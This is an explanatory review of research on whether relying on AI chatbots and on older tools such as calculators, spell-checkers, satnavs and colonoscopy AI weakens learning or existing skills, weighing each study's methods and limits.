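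In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic from earlier in the course, pupils practised on a set of problems, and they then took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. Some classes used their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers.

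In the trial, pupils given GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam than pupils who had no AI. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the underlying scores.

| How pupils practised | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The 17% fall was about five points, from a low starting point. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but pupils who used it did about as well on the exam as pupils with a textbook.

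Pupils couldn't tell how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had done worse on the exam or learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had. Pupils who don't notice that they learned less have no reason to use the chatbot differently.

Bastani and colleagues also asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and only 51% of its answers were correct. Pupils might therefore have done badly because they learned wrong methods from it. To check this, the researchers compared the problems that the chatbot usually got right with those it usually got wrong.

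During practice, pupils' marks closely followed the chatbot's accuracy. On problems where it made no mistakes, they scored about 36 points higher than pupils without AI, roughly the same improvement as with GPT Tutor. Where it always used faulty reasoning, they scored about nine points lower, so many of them were plainly copying. But the chatbot's faulty reasoning during practice made no clear difference to exam marks. The researchers conclude that pupils did worse on the exam mainly because they had let the chatbot do the work. That is the likelier explanation, but the analysis doesn't settle it. For problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated loss on the exam was 3.5 points, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no loss.

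The comparison between the two chatbots has a similar weakness. GPT Tutor gave hints, but it also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The trial shows that these features together prevented the loss, but not how much the hints contributed.

Practice scores also counted towards grades, which may have made copying worse because it was the quickest way to a good mark. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Alp Sungu, as saying that students tend to use such tools as "an answer machine". Sungu also points out that the team tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would reduce the danger of wrong answers but make copying even more attractive.

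### Programmers learning a new tool

At Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin studied whether people who learn on the job face the same trade-off, and whether AI at least saves them time. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write both programs correctly if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

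According to Anthropic, the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. (The difference reported in the paper is 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

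AI saved the developers little time, if any. Those with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and those without it took about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the developers with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it. The averages may slightly understate the benefit, because four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished.

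In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI were clearly faster. The researchers saw in the recordings that people without it were getting stuck on basic Python rules unrelated to Trio. They added hints about those rules for the main experiment, and most of the time advantage disappeared. A short reference note may have provided much of the help that the assistant had been giving.

The averages also hide large differences in how people used the assistant.

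| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
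| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The four developers who delegated everything to the AI finished about five and a half minutes sooner than the average developer without AI, but scored 28 points lower. If they need Trio again and spend more than five and a half minutes learning what they missed, they will have lost time overall. The seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about the same as those without AI and finished about three minutes sooner.

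These groups are tiny and self-selected. The four people who kept asking the assistant to fix errors were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz, but they may have been the ones who found Trio hardest.

### Later recall and brain activity

A quiz taken straight after a task is weak evidence of what people will remember later. André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), a randomised trial, tested Brazilian students after a delay and found that those who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less. Momentary annoyance at losing the chatbot can't explain a result on a delayed test, so the finding makes it more likely that some of the other losses are real gaps in learning. But remembering facts is different from being able to carry out a procedure, such as adding fractions.

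A better-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), used scalp sensors (EEG) to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays. The researchers found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote with ChatGPT. They describe the risk of writing with AI as "cognitive debt".

The recordings are weak evidence of a loss of ability. The study was small, so a few unusual people could have changed the averages. More importantly, people who have a chatbot write an essay have less to do, so less activity is to be expected even if they can still write just as well on their own. To show a loss of ability, researchers need to compare how well people write without help afterwards.

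### Practice with AI that helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, made that comparison and found a gain. They gave 211 students at a US college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Staff watched the students, and almost nobody in the group barred from AI used it while writing.

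Students then took a test without any help. Those who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a second unaided test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. These gains are modest. The first is about a third of a question on a five-question test. Some of it may have come from cheating, since students who had been allowed AI broke that test's rules more often, but the researchers estimate that cheating explains a modest share of the gain at most.

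Students who used AI wrote essays that were hardly better than those of students who didn't. A week later, everyone wrote a second essay on the same topic without AI, and the students who had used it the first time wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

One likely reason is that students with AI used their time differently. They spent just as long on the assignment, but 12% less of it writing and 10% more reading and looking things up. They also enjoyed it more. About a third of those who used AI mainly had it draft the essay for them, and any improvement in their essays disappeared once they had to write alone. About half mainly had it explain things, and their higher test scores lasted. Again, students chose how to use it.

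Unlike the pupils in Turkey, these students estimated the benefit of AI fairly accurately once they had used it. Students who hadn't been allowed to use it overestimated how much it would help.

AI may also have taught people something at work. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents who received an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. They resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to write more like the best agents.

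This evidence is valuable because it comes from real jobs over a longer period, but it is less reliable than evidence from a randomized trial. The researchers studied a single firm and had to rely on outages instead of taking the assistant away from agents at random.

AI can also leave people's abilities much as they were. Shen and Tamkin cite experiments in which people used AI to write short pieces, such as a Facebook post or a welcoming email. Their writing was better with AI, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next piece they wrote alone. Of the results here, this may be the closest to what happens when someone asks a chatbot to polish an email.

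### Who does the thinking

Most of these results fit the explanation that people learn little from a task done with AI unless they still have to work something out themselves. A support agent reads a suggested reply, decides whether to change it and sees how the customer reacts. A pupil who copies an answer does none of this. Tsipursky proposes much the same explanation, and adds that nobody has tested it directly.

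AI help can be very effective when learners do the work themselves instead of delegating it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures, several times the gain that Contractor and Reyes found.

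However, the experiments cannot prove this explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, but not to different ways of thinking. A better test would give everyone the same accurate chatbot and randomly assign some people to ask only for hints and others only for answers. Even then, some would ignore their instructions, and some would read a full answer carefully enough to learn from it.

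What people are trying to learn probably matters as well. The students in Contractor and Reyes' experiment needed information about a topic they knew little about, and a chatbot is good at supplying that. People doing fractions already knew, or had just seen, how to add and multiply them. They needed practice, which a chatbot can't do for them. If this difference matters, AI would help people more with understanding gene editing than with getting faster at arithmetic, however carefully they used it.

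### Missed practice or lost skill

Very little of this research shows that people lost a skill they already had. The developers had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose, but they learned less about it than they would have without AI. The pupils in Turkey had covered their topics earlier in the course but were still learning them, and the exam mainly measured what they had gained from about an hour of practice.

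The fraction experiments come closer, because the participants were adults who had learned fractions at school. People who asked for answers outright also scored lower on the test than they had at the start, but the test was harder. It began with (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, whereas the opening problems each had a single step, such as 2/3 × 1/2. Unlike the others, people who copied the answers had not practised these longer problems in between. They are also unlikely to have forgotten how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. More likely, they missed some practice and then gave up sooner.

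Many participants were unsure of fractions to begin with. In the second experiment, more than half missed at least one of the three opening problems, which they worked on without a chatbot. A few minutes of practice noticeably improves a skill people are unsure of, so those who skip the practice end up noticeably worse at it than those who do it.

Most adults have done thousands of sums like 27 + 56, so they would learn almost nothing from doing one more and lose almost nothing by asking a chatbot. Experiments lasting an hour can't show whether they would slow down after years of asking. Studies of doctors' detection rates and of calculators, which followed people for much longer, are a better guide.

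For a child, working out the same sum may be the whole point of the lesson. Liu and colleagues note that pupils who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even though fractions may look like something to leave to a calculator. Their participants were adults, so the experiments don't test this. The Turkish trial is better evidence about young learners, and the pupils who ended up worse off in it were those whose chatbot would simply tell them the answer.

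## Skills after months or years of using a tool

A direct test of whether chatbots weaken everyday skills would take years. Researchers would measure how well adults add, spell and remember, randomly give some of them a chatbot, and retest everyone without it much later. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, and nobody appears to have run such a test. The closest evidence comes from studies of calculators, spell-checkers, search engines, satnavs and an AI tool that helps doctors find growths in the bowel. Most of these studies involved people who were still learning, lasted only minutes, or followed very few people.

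### Calculators in maths lessons

Using a calculator is the closest match to asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 research reports on pupils who used calculators in school. In every grade except fourth, pupils of average ability who used a calculator alongside ordinary teaching got better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic and at solving problems. In fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

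This may be because children of that age are still learning long multiplication and division, so a calculator replaces practice they need. But with so many grades to compare, one bad result could also be due to chance.

*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies using a method based on Hembree's. Ellington's 2003 article covered 54 studies and separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't. Pupils who used calculators in both lessons and tests improved at arithmetic and problem-solving, though the arithmetic gain is unsurprising because the calculator did the arithmetic. When tests banned calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hinder pupils' skills.

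These findings are reassuring about adding calculators to maths lessons. They are much weaker evidence about people who stop doing sums by hand, because the pupils still had ordinary lessons and kept practising. Ellington's dissertation also had too little data to show whether pupils kept their skills afterwards. The research therefore can't show how well a pupil will add after 25 years with a calculator on their phone.

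The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up* quotes a 2008 warning from the US National Mathematics Advisory Panel that calculators will harm fluency to the degree that they stop calculation from becoming automatic. The risk is small for a pupil who already knows that seven eights are 56, but one who never learns it will have to look it up whenever a longer problem needs it.

Chatbots may be riskier for pupils' skills than calculators. A pupil using a calculator on a word problem must still decide which numbers to multiply, but a chatbot can make that decision too. The two tools differ little for an adult who only wants 27 + 56.

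### Spell-checkers and missed errors

In 2005, Dennis Galletta and colleagues published an experiment in which students proofread a one-page business letter, some with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker and some without it. The software missed some of the letter's mistakes and flagged some correct phrases.

| Average number of errors | Software off | Software on |
|---|---|---|
| Students with higher verbal scores | 5 | 16 |
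| Students with lower verbal scores | 12.3 | 17 |

The stronger students made about seven fewer errors than the weaker ones with the software off, but only one fewer with it on. They had apparently relied on the software to find the mistakes, and accepted some of its bad suggestions.

This is overreliance rather than deskilling. Similar students did well on the same letter with the software off, so those who did badly with it on could probably have found the errors without it. Someone who overlooks "form" where they meant "from" can usually spell both words. A current chatbot would also catch most mistakes of that kind, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many errors people would miss today.

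Long-term studies of spelling ability itself are hard to find, and writing tools could either improve it or weaken it. Writers may learn from a spell-checker that underlines "borwn" and offers "brown", because they see the right spelling every time. If a chatbot returns a clean copy of the whole text instead, they have no reason to look at the corrections and may not learn from them.

### Search engines and memory

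The best-known research on search engines and memory is a set of four experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in 2011. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them afterwards than those who believed it would save them. In another, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

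A 2018 project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one of Sparrow's, and failed to reproduce her result. In that experiment, people named the colours of printed words. After difficult trivia questions, words such as "Google" had slowed them down, supposedly because they were already thinking of looking up the answers. The failed replication casts doubt on whether hard questions make people think of the internet, but it didn't test whether people forget what a computer has saved. Schooler and Storm tested that and reported in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well if they trusted the computer to keep it.

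In a 2024 meta-analysis, Gong and Yang found an overall effect of intensive searching, which was weaker among people who already knew more about a subject. But they pooled experiments with surveys, and memory with measures such as mental load and people's opinions of their own minds, so the average is hard to interpret.

Ngai and Gilbert cite Sparrow's work for the claim that offloading may reduce people's memory for the information they offload. Losing that information is a much smaller loss than a decline in memory itself. Someone who doesn't know a friend's phone number because it is in their phone may still learn new numbers as quickly as ever. A person who gets "relish" from a chatbot may forget it by the next day without becoming any worse at learning words. The experiments, like those on carryover from Google, lasted minutes, so they can't show what years of searching do.

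### Thirteen drivers, three years later

In a study published in 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested how well 50 regular drivers found their way around virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

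Testing the same people twice is the right way to look for a decline, and few studies of everyday tools do it. But with only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers can create or hide a pattern. In a group that small, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so any significant result probably exaggerates the true effect.

The drivers also chose how much to use GPS, so someone whose sense of direction was already getting worse might have started to use it more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this, because the heavier users had not felt they had a poor sense of direction. That supports their argument, although people don't always notice their own weaknesses. Ngai and Gilbert, who cite the study, say only that too much GPS use "could potentially" lead to a decline.

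If the decline is real, it may not extend to simple sums. A driver who always follows a satnav gets almost no other practice at planning a route, but people who ask a chatbot for sums still deal with numbers all day in prices, times and recipes. Adding two numbers is also a far easier skill to keep.

### Doctors who used AI for three months

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with it on some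 days and without it on others.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 that doctors did without AI in about the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after AI was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

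All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so unlike most people in the short experiments, they had a well-established skill to lose.

 

But the study compares two periods without a control group of centres that carried on without AI, and other things changed between them. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

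The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

The results on days with AI also make it less likely that a loss of unaided skill is the whole explanation. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. According to a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight points in randomised trials. If the patients had stayed the same and doctors had become worse only when working alone, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because using it makes doctors worse on the days without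 it. Both explanations could be partly right, and the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

Detection fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that had done best beforehand, and by about four points and one point at the others. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good spell gives way to an ordinary one. That would explain why some centres fell further than others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the centres as a group had just had an unusually good few months.

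The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods. They may therefore have been missing mainly less serious growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

### Later studies of the same skill

In June 2026, a Norwegian trial reported no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), ran for three years at a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms.

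| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On alternate dates, while still using AI on others | 28.4% → 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | After the AI had gone | 28.3% → 27.2% (not significant) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | After the AI had gone | 31.9% → 36.3% (not significant) |
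| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI, while still using it in others | No decline |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Norwegian one covers patients with any polyp of at least 5 mm and the Polish one covers patients with an adenoma of any size. If doctors had begun to miss only growths smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian percentage wouldn't have shown it.

The study was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. The result for the six experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five points, slightly less than the fall in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

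Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss was temporary. These doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have searched less carefully without it because they were used to its help. On this account, the habit would fade once they stopped using AI altogether. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, for much longer, and their unaided detection didn't fall. Either something else explains the difference, or the Japanese doctors' growing experience hid a loss.

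*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial published with the Japanese study, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the study team included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team accepts that studies of deskilling have used methods too different to allow a firm conclusion.

In a reply to critics including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and two of his co-authors have since described their study as meant to generate hypotheses. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also treats the Polish result as an early signal that doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are. News reports have been less careful. Scientific American states that doctors' performance dropped "whenever the system was unavailable", as if the study had shown that the AI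 was the cause.

Even a firm result would be only partly relevant to simple tasks. Recalling that 7 + 6 makes 13 doesn't require the constant attention needed to spot a faint growth on a moving image, and that attention can slip within weeks.

### What surveys can't show

Surveys cover far more people, and several have linked AI use to weaker thinking. A 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, cited earlier, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting in more.

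Also in 2025, Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the UK and found a correlation of −0.68 between how much they used AI and their critical thinking. Younger people used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking. The correlation is unusually strong for this kind of research, which may be partly because people answered both sets of questions in the same survey.

Neither survey shows that anyone's thinking got worse, because neither measured it before people began using AI. Weaker thinkers may use AI more. Suppose 100 people score 80 on a test of thinking and another 100 score 60. If 20 of the stronger group and 60 of the weaker group use AI heavily, the heavy users will average 65 and the others about 73, even though AI hasn't changed anybody's score. Age, education or type of job could create a gap in the same way.

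Self-reports add another problem. Lee and colleagues asked people how much effort they had put into particular tasks, but putting in less effort, as someone does when adding up a bill on a calculator, is different from being less able. People are also poor judges of their own abilities. The Turkish pupils, for example, did not notice that they had learned less.

In a 2026 survey, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues asked 119 software engineers questions such as how often they felt restless without AI or had tried and failed to cut down. Most described what the researchers call functional dependence, meaning that AI had become part of their routine because it was useful. Some turned to it before documentation or colleagues, but they still checked its output. Trouble cutting down was less common.

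The researchers recruited only people who already used AI at work, and did not aim to measure how common these habits are. They also asked the engineers to imagine arriving at work one day to find no AI. The answers show how much the engineers think they would miss it, but finding out how well they could manage without it would require taking it away.

### Is losing the skill a fair trade?

Even if a tool weakens a skill, the loss may not matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

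This is one surgeon's recollection, but the argument is good. People who spend less time practising a skill they no longer need can spend more on something else. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and suggest that a doctor whose AI reliably spots growths may pay more attention to reaching every part of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did this. If they did, counting the adenomas they found on days without AI would have shown their decline in spotting growths but missed any improvement in these other skills.

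The trade depends on the tool being available when people need it. A driver whose phone has no signal can usually stop and ask for directions, so losing some sense of direction may be a tolerable risk. A hospital can't postpone everything during an outage. Eric Poon, a health information officer at Duke Health, told Tanner that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". That discomfort is a reason for hospitals to check whether doctors have lost a skill, though it doesn't prove that they have.

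People may also need a skill to catch the tool's mistakes, or their own mistakes in using it. Someone who means to add 27 and 56 but types 27 + 65 will get 92, and will notice the error only if they know the answer should be a little over 80. A rough estimate is enough for this, so the ability to estimate may be worth keeping even if the ability to do long division by hand isn't. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors who use AI in colonoscopy may start looking for its markings instead of for growths, and so miss whatever the AI misses.

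Other skills matter because harder ones depend on them, as algebra depends on fractions. This applies mostly to learners. An adult who stopped using algebra decades ago loses little by forgetting how to divide fractions, unless they need to help a child with homework.

Giving up a skill for a tool can be a bad trade on very small tasks, even if the tool never fails. In the invented figures for 27 + 56, doing the sum takes four seconds, and asking a chatbot without checking the answer takes nine. Someone who could no longer add would spend an extra five seconds on every sum, or about five hours a year at ten sums a day. Giving up a skill makes most sense when the tool is much faster or more accurate than the person, as a calculator is for long division.

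People have to keep using any skill worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI turned off, and separate checks on how well doctors do with and without it. Unlike practising simple arithmetic, practising medicine without AI may put patients at risk. If AI really does raise detection by eight percentage points, doctors who work without it on 100 patients will miss adenomas in about eight patients that they would have found with it. That is a good reason to practise on simulations.
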